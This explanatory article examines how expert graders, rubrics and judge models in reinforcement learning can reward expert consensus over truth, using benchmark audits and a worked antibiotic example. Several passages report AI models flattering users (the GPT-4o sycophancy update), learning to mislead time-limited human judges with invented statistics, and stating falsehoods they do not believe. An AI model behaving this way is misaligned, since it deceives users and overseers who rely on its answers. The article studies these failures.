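# How expert grading can train AI models toward consensus instead of truth

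## Why graders who know more than users are employed

Expert grading is a method of training artificial intelligence (AI) models in which specialists, or programs that contain specialists' answers, score what a model writes. Training then makes highly scored answers more common. Developers use the method mainly on large language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a specialist can usually tell whether an answer about a drug or a contract is right, while an ordinary user often cannot. But the score measures agreement with the specialist, so it measures truth only when the specialist is right.

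This work now employs many people. Gold's CNN report *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (2026) describes an emergency physician who asks a model questions from her own practice and steps in when its answers look misleading, alarmist or unsafe. She works through Mercor, a company that recruits specialists in medicine, law, finance and other fields for AI laboratories. Mercor's experts write a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one, and score the model's responses against it. Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Gold cites an analyst who values the whole industry at $17 billion or more.

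### How a model learns from grades

Before grading begins, a model has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, and usually to imitate a smaller set of good responses. It can therefore answer most questions in several ways, some right and some wrong. Reinforcement learning uses grades to change how often the model gives each answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses with one or more reward signals, and update it to make the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. They repeat this with many prompts.

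People cannot score every response in a loop of that size. The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, people rank a sample of responses. Developers then combine the rankings where several people judged the same response. They use the result to build a reward model, a second program that can score any response. The reward model then grades responses instead of people while the language model trains. Developers can also score answers against a stored answer key or use a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's answers.

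Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, gave a model 1 point if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". If the grader accepts an answer with probability *p*, answering scores *p* points on average, so it beats abstaining when *p* is above one half, whether or not the answer is true. A grader who rejects many true answers can therefore make abstaining score higher where the model is usually right, and one who accepts many false answers can make guessing score higher where it is usually wrong. Yue and Vance also point out that a reward can only choose among answers the model already gives, so a grader who knows the right answer cannot reward it if the model never produces it.

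### One question, four answers

An invented example is the question of how many days an adult with a certain chest infection should take a certain antibiotic. The true answer, T, is the shortest course that cures as many patients as any longer course would. Most people would say two days, because by then the fever has gone and they feel well. This answer, L, is wrong because patients who follow it relapse. Specialists answer ten days, which is also the length given in their guidelines. This answer is X.

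In the first version of the question, the specialists are right and T is ten days. In the second, they settled on ten days long ago out of caution, but a five-day course would have cured just as many patients, so T is five days and X is wrong.

The model's own best guess is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, given everything it has learned. This guess can match the truth, the experts' answer, the lay grader's answer or none of them. A model trained mostly on patients' forum posts might answer two days, and one trained mostly on guidelines might answer ten. A model that combined the results of many small trials might answer five before the specialists do.

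An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the model considers most probable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms mathematically and treats the evaluator's best guess as a separate quantity, which may differ from both the truth and the model's belief. A model that believes "five days" and says "ten days" is dishonest in both versions of the question, although its answer happens to be truthful in the first. A model that believes "ten days" and says so is honest in both versions but truthful only in the first.

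The distinction matters in practice because a model's beliefs can become more accurate without the model becoming more honest. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave models a reason to state something false, then asked them neutral questions about the same matter to find out what each believed. Models built with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. No model in the benchmark's main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

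Developers cannot easily reward honesty directly because they cannot reliably tell what a model believes. Instead, they reward answers that look true and hope this also makes the model honest. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) preferred truthfulness to honesty as the standard, partly because checking it requires no theory of machine belief. They also pointed out that if honesty were the only rule, a model rewarded for a false answer could comply by coming to believe it, which they called "strategic delusion".

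The table shows which answer each kind of grader rewards. The grader in the bottom row always knows the truth, and no developer has such a grader.

| Grader | Version 1: experts right (X = T) | Version 2: experts wrong (X ≠ T) |
|---|---|---|
| Lay grader | L, two days (false) | L, two days (false) |
| Informed grader | X, ten days (true) | X, ten days (false) |
| Perfect grader | T, ten days (true) | T, five days (true) |

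Suppose ten samples from the untrained model give "two days" six times, "ten days" three times and "five days" once. Common training methods compare each score with the average of its group. Under the lay grader, the average is 0.6, the two-day answers score 0.4 above it, and training makes them more frequent. Under the informed grader, the average is 0.3, the ten-day answers score 0.7 above it, and after enough rounds the model gives "ten days" nearly every time. In the first version of the question, where "ten days" is correct, training with the informed grader has replaced a dangerous error with the truth. In the second, where "five days" is correct, it has left a much milder error, which is still an improvement for patients, but the one correct answer has disappeared.

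### What happens when the grader knows too little

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the launch, users in a small trial had liked the new model, but some of the company's expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and later called that the wrong decision. The episode is limited evidence, since several changes were made at once and the fault was more in the model's manner than in its factual accuracy, but it shows users approving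 of something that more experienced judges had begun to doubt.

Expertise is the right qualification for only some grading jobs. Coyne distinguishes graders who extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, graders who supply evidence, and graders who have authority to decide because they represent the public. On questions of fact, developers should choose graders for what they know and may leave out people who lack the relevant knowledge, but specialists have no special authority to decide how a chatbot ought to behave towards the public. The case for informed graders is strongest on factual questions like the antibiotic one.

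For some time, the best-known experimental support for that case was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They distinguished three rewards. The first is correctness, which is too expensive to use in large-scale training because establishing it takes experts working without a time limit. The second is the rating that one person gives in a few minutes. The third is an automatic stand-in for that rating, and is the reward used in training. They worried that a model trained on the stand-in would learn to get higher ratings from people without becoming more correct.

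The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the model's answers from before and after training. The judges had three minutes per story question and ten per program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

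After the models were trained, the judges approved their answers more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the story task (under two reward models) and by 14.3 points on programming. Correctness hardly changed. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted (the false positive rate) rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the two story experiments, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Some story answers relied on invented statistics, and some faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

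These judges could read or program well, but they lacked time. The people who set the correct answers for the story task were also readers, three to five per question, but they had no time limit. "Informed" therefore has to cover graders who have access to the evidence as well as those with a professional title.

The study is now much weaker evidence than it first seemed. While trying to build on the original code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that it cut the stories to a small fraction of their length before the model in training saw them. By their estimate, 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The model therefore could not learn to be right, and the reward model, which saw none of the story, could reward only how an argument sounded. In their rerun of the original setup,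 the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed one of the three experiments, the story task with a reward model built from general chat preferences. They gave the full story to both the model and its grader, switched to a newer model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. In a further run, they used the newer model with the truncated stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result.

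Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two experiments, although they found that the programming task also cut off roughly a third of its problems. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information, since real graders do not read everything either. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But their re-analysis removes the evidence that an ordinary, competently built training run produces the effect at anything like the reported size.

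On balance, the correction supports using informed graders. In the faulty setup, the grader could not see the evidence, and the model learned nothing useful. Once both the grader and the model could see it, the model learned to answer correctly. The correction does not show how much of that improvement came from informing the grader and how much from informing the model.

### The gap that remains

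Informed graders still make mistakes. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with doctoral-level training checked claims in AI-written research reports within their own fields. They chose the reports they felt surest about, and their full pay depended on hidden test items, but their accuracy was 60.8%. The claims were complicated and time was limited, so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy on textbook questions, but training increasingly involves complicated claims.

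Sometimes only a minority of the graders chose the stored answer. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski describes a collection of internet comments that people had labelled by emotion. The official label for one comment was "approval", which only two of the five people who read it had chosen.

Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that "every mechanism we can specify would make errors" in judging truth, and that settling on one mechanism could lead people to accept its errors as fact. Friedl and colleagues state formally that the best any evaluator can do is reward its own best guess.

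Suppose lay graders reward the true answer on 60 out of 100 questions and informed graders on 90. Switching to informed graders cuts the number of questions with a false reward from 40 to 10, an improvement any developer would accept. Specialists can catch a lay grader's mistakes, but nobody in the process is in a position to notice the specialists' own mistakes on the remaining 10 questions. More training with the same graders will not help, because the true answers to those questions receive no reward.

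## How an expert's view becomes a reward

To grade as many answers as training requires, developers record some of an expert's judgement in advance and have software apply it. Each step in this process keeps only part of what the expert thinks. Someone chooses a question, and an expert writes the answer key. A person or a program may then break the key into a rubric. A judge model scores new answers, and the training program turns each score into a reward.

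### Choosing questions and writing keys

Experts influence the result before they answer anything, by deciding which questions are worth asking and which have a clear answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions, taking about an hour for each question and its answer key. The researchers wanted questions that left no doubt about whether a response was right. Three people then graded each of 1,200 model responses to these questions and to 40 maths and reasoning questions. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no consensus or settled on "not sure".

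That is a sensible way to test judge models. But if a developer builds a training set this way, the cases that divide experts never reach the model, and nothing in the data shows that those cases existed.

A key also tends to record one answer where the expert knows of several. One finance question is about telephones leased for two years at a total cost of $21,000. The key gives the expense for the first nine months as $7,875, which is the cost spread evenly over the lease. The accounting standard permits this simplified treatment for cheap assets, but a company may instead use the ordinary treatment, which records the lease as an asset and a debt and gives different figures. An accountant would recognise both treatments, but an answer based on the ordinary one would not match the key.

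An answer key also doesn't usually show how many experts would have given the same answer. According to *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), most existing datasets of human judgements hold only one annotation per item, so a unanimous view and a narrow majority look identical. At this stage, keys are better at recording the expert's reasons. The finance keys, for example, include the full working as well as the final figure.

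### Deriving a rubric

Many questions have no single figure to check, and for these developers often use a rubric. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a system that writes rubrics automatically, sometimes with an expert's answer or reasoning as background. It labels each criterion critical, major or minor, with a weight of 5, 3 or 1. A judge model marks each criterion as passed or failed, and the score is

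score = (total weight of the criteria passed) ÷ (total weight of all criteria).

The judge sees the model's answer and one criterion at a time. It does not see the original question or the expert's answer, so anything the expert wrote that did not become a criterion has no effect on the score.

Tkachenko and colleagues also tried deriving criteria from an expert's reference answer. A model listed a candidate answer's flaws by comparing it with the expert's, and another model call turned those flaws into new criteria. The criteria tended to overfit by requiring the expert's particular details or choice of solution, which risked penalising valid alternatives. The researchers give no figures for how often this happened.

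Take the version of the antibiotic question in which the specialists are right and the course should last ten days. Suppose an expert writes this paragraph:

"Take it for ten days. You will probably feel well after two, but that is no reason to stop, because bacteria survive in the lungs. Set a phone alarm for each dose, and have a chest X-ray after six weeks. A shorter course may be enough for young, healthy patients, but I have not seen good trials."

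A second doctor would give different but equally sound advice: "Take it for ten days, even once you feel better. In trials, patients who stopped early fell ill again more often. Keep the tablets in a weekly pill box, and come back if you are still breathless when the course ends." The table shows how this answer scores on a five-item rubric drawn from the first paragraph. It also shows the scores for a copy of the expert's advice and for a copy changed only to say "seven days" instead of "ten".

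| Criterion | Weight | Copy of the expert | Second doctor's answer | Copy with "seven days" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the length as ten days | 5 | pass | pass | fail |
| Warns against stopping on feeling well | 3 | pass | pass | pass |
| Explains that bacteria survive in the lungs | 3 | pass | fail | pass |
| Recommends a chest X-ray after six weeks | 3 | pass | fail | pass |
| Recommends a phone alarm | 1 | pass | fail | pass |
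| **Score** | **15** | **1.00** | **0.53** | **0.67** |

The second doctor's answer is correct but scores lower than one that gets the length of the course wrong. The expert's doubt about young patients is lost because no criterion covers it. If five days is enough, as in the other version of the question, the sentence expressing that doubt was the most valuable one in the paragraph.

A careful rubric writer could avoid much of this by giving more weight to the length of the course and accepting any reliable way of remembering doses. Rubricon's instructions tell the model not to add criteria that are too specific to one approach. The problem also arises when people write the rubric. HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, also contains answers written by physicians. Tkachenko and colleagues found that these answers do not score highly on the rubrics.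 Evidently, a list of everything a good answer might contain can differ a good deal from what a doctor would write.

### What the judge model uses

Some judge models do see the expert's answer, and it helps them greatly. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) call it "privileged information" because the grader has it and the model under test does not. They had human experts and judge models compare the same 136 pairs of solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. When the best judge could see the reference solution, its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the experts' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. That was 0.37 higher than without the solution, and the researchers describe it as approaching the quality of expert graders.

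A simple program that checked only the final answers reached 0.60, which means much of the agreement could be achieved without the expert's working. In a separate test on questions about images, giving the judges the reference answer improved their ratings by more than 0.20, while giving them a description of the image improved the ratings by at most 0.07. The judges were models from 2024, and stronger models can solve more problems without help.

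*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) separated the effect of the answer key from that of the detailed criteria. Six inexpensive judges marked the same responses to twelve open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations under three conditions. Nine of the questions had an official answer. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges.

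Reliability was 0.880 when the judges had both the criteria and the official answer, and 0.888 without the criteria, which is no measurable change. When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and the judges graded more generously. They still separated strong answers from weak ones on a maths question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of its former size.

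The study is small. No human marked the answers, so it measures whether the judges agree with one another, and they could agree just as well if they all used the same wrong answer key.

Krumdick and colleagues tested wrong keys by editing the experts' keys to contain a mistake that changed the final answer but not the style. They measured the judges' agreement with human experts by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement averaged 0.69 with the correct keys, 0.46 with no key and 0.21 with the subtly wrong ones. Keys that GPT-4o had written and people had verified gave 0.61. A key therefore helps mainly because it is correct, whoever wrote it, and a key with a plausible mistake can be worse than no key.

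In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same in a more practical setting. Their judges checked the values that AI agents enter when they use software, such as the vehicle number in a car-hire request. In references that named the correct value, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two benchmarks, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58.

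Even without a misleading reference, the judges accepted a correct value less often when they had no text that gave it. Any right answer that a judge would have to derive for itself is therefore at a disadvantage. The judges were models of up to 27 billion parameters, smaller than the leading systems, but larger models within that range still showed the effect.

### When the judge overrides the key

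Judge models can also make the opposite mistake and ignore an answer key that conflicts with what they have learned. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct keys with false ones and asked thirteen judges to mark answers strictly by the key. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o marked 98.5% of answers as instructed when the key was right, but only 49.8% when the key was a false answer picked at random from another question. GPT-5 dropped only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

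Lee and colleagues count every departure from the key as a failure, because they were testing whether judges follow instructions. But the replacement keys were false, so a judge that departed from them was sometimes right. Their detailed results show how often, and the table gives the share of answers that three of the judges accepted on SciQ. For the "plausible" keys, GPT-5 wrote mistakes that a person might really make.

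| Judge | False key | Accepted the true answer | Accepted the false answer matching the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Random | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | Plausible | 6.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Random | 76.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Plausible | 59.2% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5 | Random | 8.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5 | Plausible | 3.6% | 99.8% |

When the key was absurd, GPT-4o usually rejected both the false answer and the true one, so training on its grades would not have favoured either. Qwen-2.5-72B did favour the true answer in this case. With plausible false keys, however, all thirteen judges accepted the false answer more often than the true one, even though the researchers had kept only false keys that every judge rejected when asked about them directly. Experts' mistakes are usually plausible, so this result is more relevant, and it suggests that judges will seldom favour a correct answer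 over an expert's error.

Often the expert's answer won't conflict with the judge model's own. Judge models learn from much the same textbooks and guidelines as experts do, so they probably share many of the experts' mistakes. When Lee and colleagues replaced the original answer key with a judge's own, different answer, the judge followed the new key about as well as the original.

A judge that overrides a correct key adds an error, and judges are poor at detecting their own mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own answer to each question and then use it as the key when comparing two responses. Its agreement with experts was 0.86 when its answer was correct and 0.16 when it was wrong. On the questions it got wrong, agreement was 0.30 with no key and 0.83 with the experts' key. Following the key makes judges repeat experts' mistakes, but it also makes them useful on questions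 they cannot answer themselves.

It is sometimes unclear which kind of override has occurred. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a test question about whether a person can treat toothache at home. The model had to answer from a deliberately absurd passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The answer key was "yes", and the model's response agreed but also repeated the passage's remedies. The judge, GPT-4o, marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This was a grading error under the test's rules, although any patient would prefer that verdict.

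Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may make this problem worse. They did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge, but they point out that it held consistent beliefs on more of the test questions than the other models did, and that its accuracy fell most steeply when it had to answer from its own knowledge beside a passage that contradicted that knowledge. The drop in accuracy hardly suggests that GPT-5.2 would override a key, since it reflects the model following the passage instead of its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence from tests of its predecessor, GPT-5, which followed false keys almost every time when used as a judge.

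A judge that overrides the key at every disagreement improves the grading only if it is more accurate than the key, so the value of this policy depends on how often expert keys are wrong. Suppose the key is right on 90 questions out of 100, and the judge, without the key, would be right on 70 of those 90 and on 4 of the other 10. Always overriding would correct 4 errors and introduce 20. A judge that overrode only when it had strong grounds could do better, but the plausible-key results show little sign that these judges can pick out such cases.

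### Turning the score into a reward

The last step turns the judge's verdict into a number. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a judge scored them on a Rubricon rubric. As in the earlier antibiotic example, training depended on how far each score was above or below the average for the eight answers.

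If the three antibiotic answers formed such a group, their average score would be 0.73. The copy of the expert's answer would score 0.27 above the average, the seven-day answer 0.07 below it and the second doctor's answer 0.20 below it. Training would therefore discourage the second doctor's correct advice more strongly than the seven-day answer's wrong treatment length. The scores don't include the grader's reasons, so training can't distinguish marks lost for an error from marks lost for recommending a pill box.

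Training with this method raised the model's score on the physicians' own rubrics by 20.5% on 500 prompts it had not trained on. Scores also depend on the judge. The same final answers, marked on the same physicians' rubrics, averaged 0.74 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as judge and 0.57 with Claude Sonnet 5. If a judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, this does no harm in training, because subtracting the average removes the excess. But a preference for the expert's particular route remains after the subtraction, because it raises some answers in the group above others, and the model can learn to follow that route.

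## How often expert answer keys are wrong

Judge models usually follow the answer key even when it contains a plausible mistake, so the reliability of expert grading depends on how many keys are wrong. Developers seldom publish the keys they train on, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, sets of questions and answers that researchers use to compare models. Experts write many benchmark keys much as they write training keys, and errors also turn up in training data, such as the examples that teach models to write database queries. But many benchmarks consist of unusually hard questions, so their error rates may be higher than those of ordinary training data.

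### Six physics benchmarks

The most detailed count comes from physics, where models scored low on benchmarks although physicists who used them at work found them very capable. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to find out why by examining six benchmarks. Three of these, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, draw on existing exercises and exam questions. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research problems from many areas of physics).

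On four of the benchmarks, reviewers looked only at questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model. This filter reduced 502 questions to 250. The model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them.

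Each case received one of three labels:

- **Model error:** the question and key are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and key are sound and the model's answer is right, but the grader rejected it (a false negative).
- **Benchmark error:** the question or the key is defective.

| Benchmark | Questions in the set | Reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
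|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |

On the three sets drawn from public sources, 148 of the 152 reviewed cases were benchmark or grader errors, and the model was at fault in the other four. The reviewers saw only answers that a grader had already rejected, so this 97% is not the share of all keys that were wrong. Defective questions and keys made up at least 13% of PHYBench, 18% of UGPhysics, 26% of PRISM-Physics and 43% of HLE-Physics. The true shares could be higher, because nobody checked the questions that the model had passed, and the model and the key may have made the same mistake on some of them. On CMT-Benchmark, where specialists checked everything,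 the share was 60%.

Grader errors come from the grading software, so they are not evidence about the experts' accuracy. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key gives (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the grading program compares how expressions are written, so it gave the model no credit. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics rely on fixed rules of this kind, and grader errors account for 88 of their 130 rejections. UGPhysics, which adds a judge model to its rules, had only three grader errors among 22 rejections.

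The benchmark errors vary, but some keys are wrong. An HLE-Physics key about the apparent angles between stars has the right formula but an error in the final arithmetic. A PHYBench key for the minimum speed of a medium through which two spacecraft travel gives an expression that equals zero whatever speeds are put into it.

In other cases the question is at fault. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector but gives no distance or speed. The key is 33 nanoseconds, and the grader rejected the model's reply that the question didn't give enough information to work out the answer. UGPhysics asks whether a particle with weak damping can ever return to its resting position sooner than one with critical damping, and the key is "no". A reviewer pointed out that critical damping gives the fastest return without overshooting, but not always the fastest return overall.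 The key's author may have assumed no overshooting but left that condition out of the question.

Ansari and colleagues count defective questions and wrong keys together, so the share of keys that were wrong is unknown. CritPt's official answers are private, and all 21 errors concern the questions.

Most of the wrong keys in the audit's examples are mistakes by one expert that another expert could recognise. Such an audit cannot find a mistake the whole field shares. In the version of the antibiotic question where five days would be enough, every reviewer would have approved the ten-day key.

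### What correction did to the scores

GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose on all six benchmarks after the audit.

| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 100 | 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 100 | 74 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100 | 82 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 49 |
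| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 | 54 |

These scores are not directly comparable, because on the first four benchmarks the researchers removed defective questions instead of repairing them. The model had failed all of those questions in the audit runs, so removing them would raise its score even if nothing else changed. On HLE-Physics this could explain the whole gain. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95 right answers, and 95 out of the remaining 116 would be 82%, slightly more than the model scored.

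By the same calculation, removal explains only 30% of the gain on PHYBench and 18% on PRISM-Physics. Most of the gain on both benchmarks came from a judge model that recognised equivalent answers.

CMT-Benchmark gives the clearest evidence about errors in questions and keys. The specialists repaired 29 items and dropped one, and the researchers used the same grader before and after, so the rise from 61% to 87% came from better questions and keys. CritPt is harder to interpret. Another organisation produced the earlier score by using the official grader on all 70 problems. When Ansari and colleagues graded 56 of the problems against answers their own specialists had worked out, the model scored 82.6% before anyone had repaired a question. Either the official grader rejects many correct answers or some of the official keys are wrong, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the keys.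 The 14 problems left out may also be harder than the rest.

The reviewers' labels are also expert judgements, and on the first four benchmarks they came from doctoral students who had seen a preliminary review written by AI. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. In 34 of those they disagreed about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, and in the other 22 about whether the model had made a mistake. If all 22 had been settled against the model and the other labels had stayed the same, the model would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 rejections. The AI-written reviews are more worrying than these disagreements, because they could have pushed both students towards the same wrong label.

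### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has attracted more scrutiny than any of the specialist physics tests. Its 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Other experts reviewed the questions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers paid readers to report mistakes. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, they had removed all the errors correctly reported by April 2025, when they finalised the set.

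*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, checked 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It used independent specialists and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at about 29%.

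Phan and colleagues replied in a later revision of their paper. They had specialists review samples of the questions and let each question's author answer objections. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public set, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to count against a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method.

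The organisers' defence has some force. In several cases one reviewer knew of an essential source, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which other people cannot easily check in the literature. FutureHouse checked answers against published research, so it would count a correct but unpublished result as an error if it contradicted earlier papers. But contributors have an interest in defending their own questions, and their rebuttals may persuade reviewers who know less about the subject. Neither figure is strictly a rate of wrong keys, but even the organisers' lower one means that experts dispute more than one answer in seven, after a first audit had already led the organisers to remove or revise suspect questions.

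Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later checked the entire test in *HLE-Verified*. They combined specialists' reviews with repeated attempts by several leading models, and their own experts made the final decisions. The team approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions repaired the wording or the worked solutions, so the 1,143 revised questions can't be read as a count of wrong answers.

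Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those items, they would make up about a quarter of the questions compared. But reviewers used models' answers as part of the evidence for finding and fixing faults, so some of the gain may come from revisions that brought the keys closer to answers the models already gave.

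The organisers have since produced a smaller version themselves, called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as an updated set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, which the organisers cleaned with help from research communities.

### Why hard tests collect wrong keys

How the organisers chose questions probably caused part of the problem, as Ríos also suggests. Before human review, they tried each question on several leading models. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses.

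This test removes easy questions, but it hardly ever removes a wrong key. A model that knows the right answer will not match the wrong key, and a model that doesn't know will match it only if it makes the same mistake. Either way, the contributor sees that all the models failed. The best questions also won prizes of $500 to $5,000, so contributors had reason to welcome that result.

Keeping only the questions that models fail can greatly increase the share with wrong answer keys. Phan and colleagues recorded over 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and the models were marked wrong on about 13,000 of them. Suppose each attempt was a separate question, 5% had wrong keys, and the models were marked wrong on all of those. Then 3,500 of the 13,000 remaining questions, or 27%, would have wrong keys, more than five times the original share. The real figure is unknown, because contributors could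 try a question more than once and reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000. But a reviewer with five minutes per question would find it hard to undo an increase that large.

Shortening an existing test can have the same effect. Artificial Analysis now reports a "hard subset" of CritPt's second version, which leaves out the 30 problems that seven leading models solved on every attempt and keeps the other 40. That makes sense for comparing strong models, since they all score full marks on the rest. But any wrong key in the original 70 is very likely to be among the 40. If four keys were wrong and all four stayed in, the share of wrong keys would rise from 6% to 10%. A developer who drops training questions that a model always gets right also concentrates wrong keys.

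### When the expert checks again

It is easiest to establish that an answer key is wrong when the expert who wrote it agrees, as happened in a recent test of theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, who typically took a calculation from their own recent work and changed some of its conditions. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The researchers converted the answers to hard-to-guess numbers so that grading did not depend on how a formula was written.

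GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model using web search and programming tools, at first appeared to have failed several problems. When the researchers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each of those cases, the specialists' corrected solution agreed with the model's. The model's final score was 49 out of 50, and the researchers describe the wording of the remaining problem as slightly imprecise.

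The specialists knew that the model disagreed with them before they checked their work, so their corrections were not fully independent of it. But they were checking calculations in their own fields, where an error can be traced to a particular line, and they had no obvious reason to concede. Their corrections are therefore strong evidence that a model can be right where a leading expert is wrong. They are weaker evidence of how often experts are wrong, because Chandra and colleagues do not give the number of corrections. The specialists also took a closer look because the model disagreed, so any error it shared with them would have remained in the key.

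Few other fields have such a clear way to settle a dispute. A doctor who disagrees with a model's answer of a five-day course of treatment may need a new trial to find the mistake, because there is no derivation to reread.

### Who is wrong when the model and the key disagree

When a model's answer differs from the key, either may be wrong, and which is more likely to be wrong depends on how accurate each is. For example, a set of 1,000 questions might have 50 wrong keys, or 5%. This example assumes that each question has one right answer, that the grader recognises it in any form, and that the model is equally accurate whether the key is right or wrong.

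| | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Key right, model wrong | 95 | 19 |
| Key wrong, model right | 45 | 49 |
| Share of these cases in which the key is wrong | 32% | 72% |

In general, if *k* is the share of wrong keys and *a* is the model's accuracy, the key is at fault in this share of the disagreements:

*k* × *a* ÷ [*k* × *a* + (1 − *k*) × (1 − *a*)].

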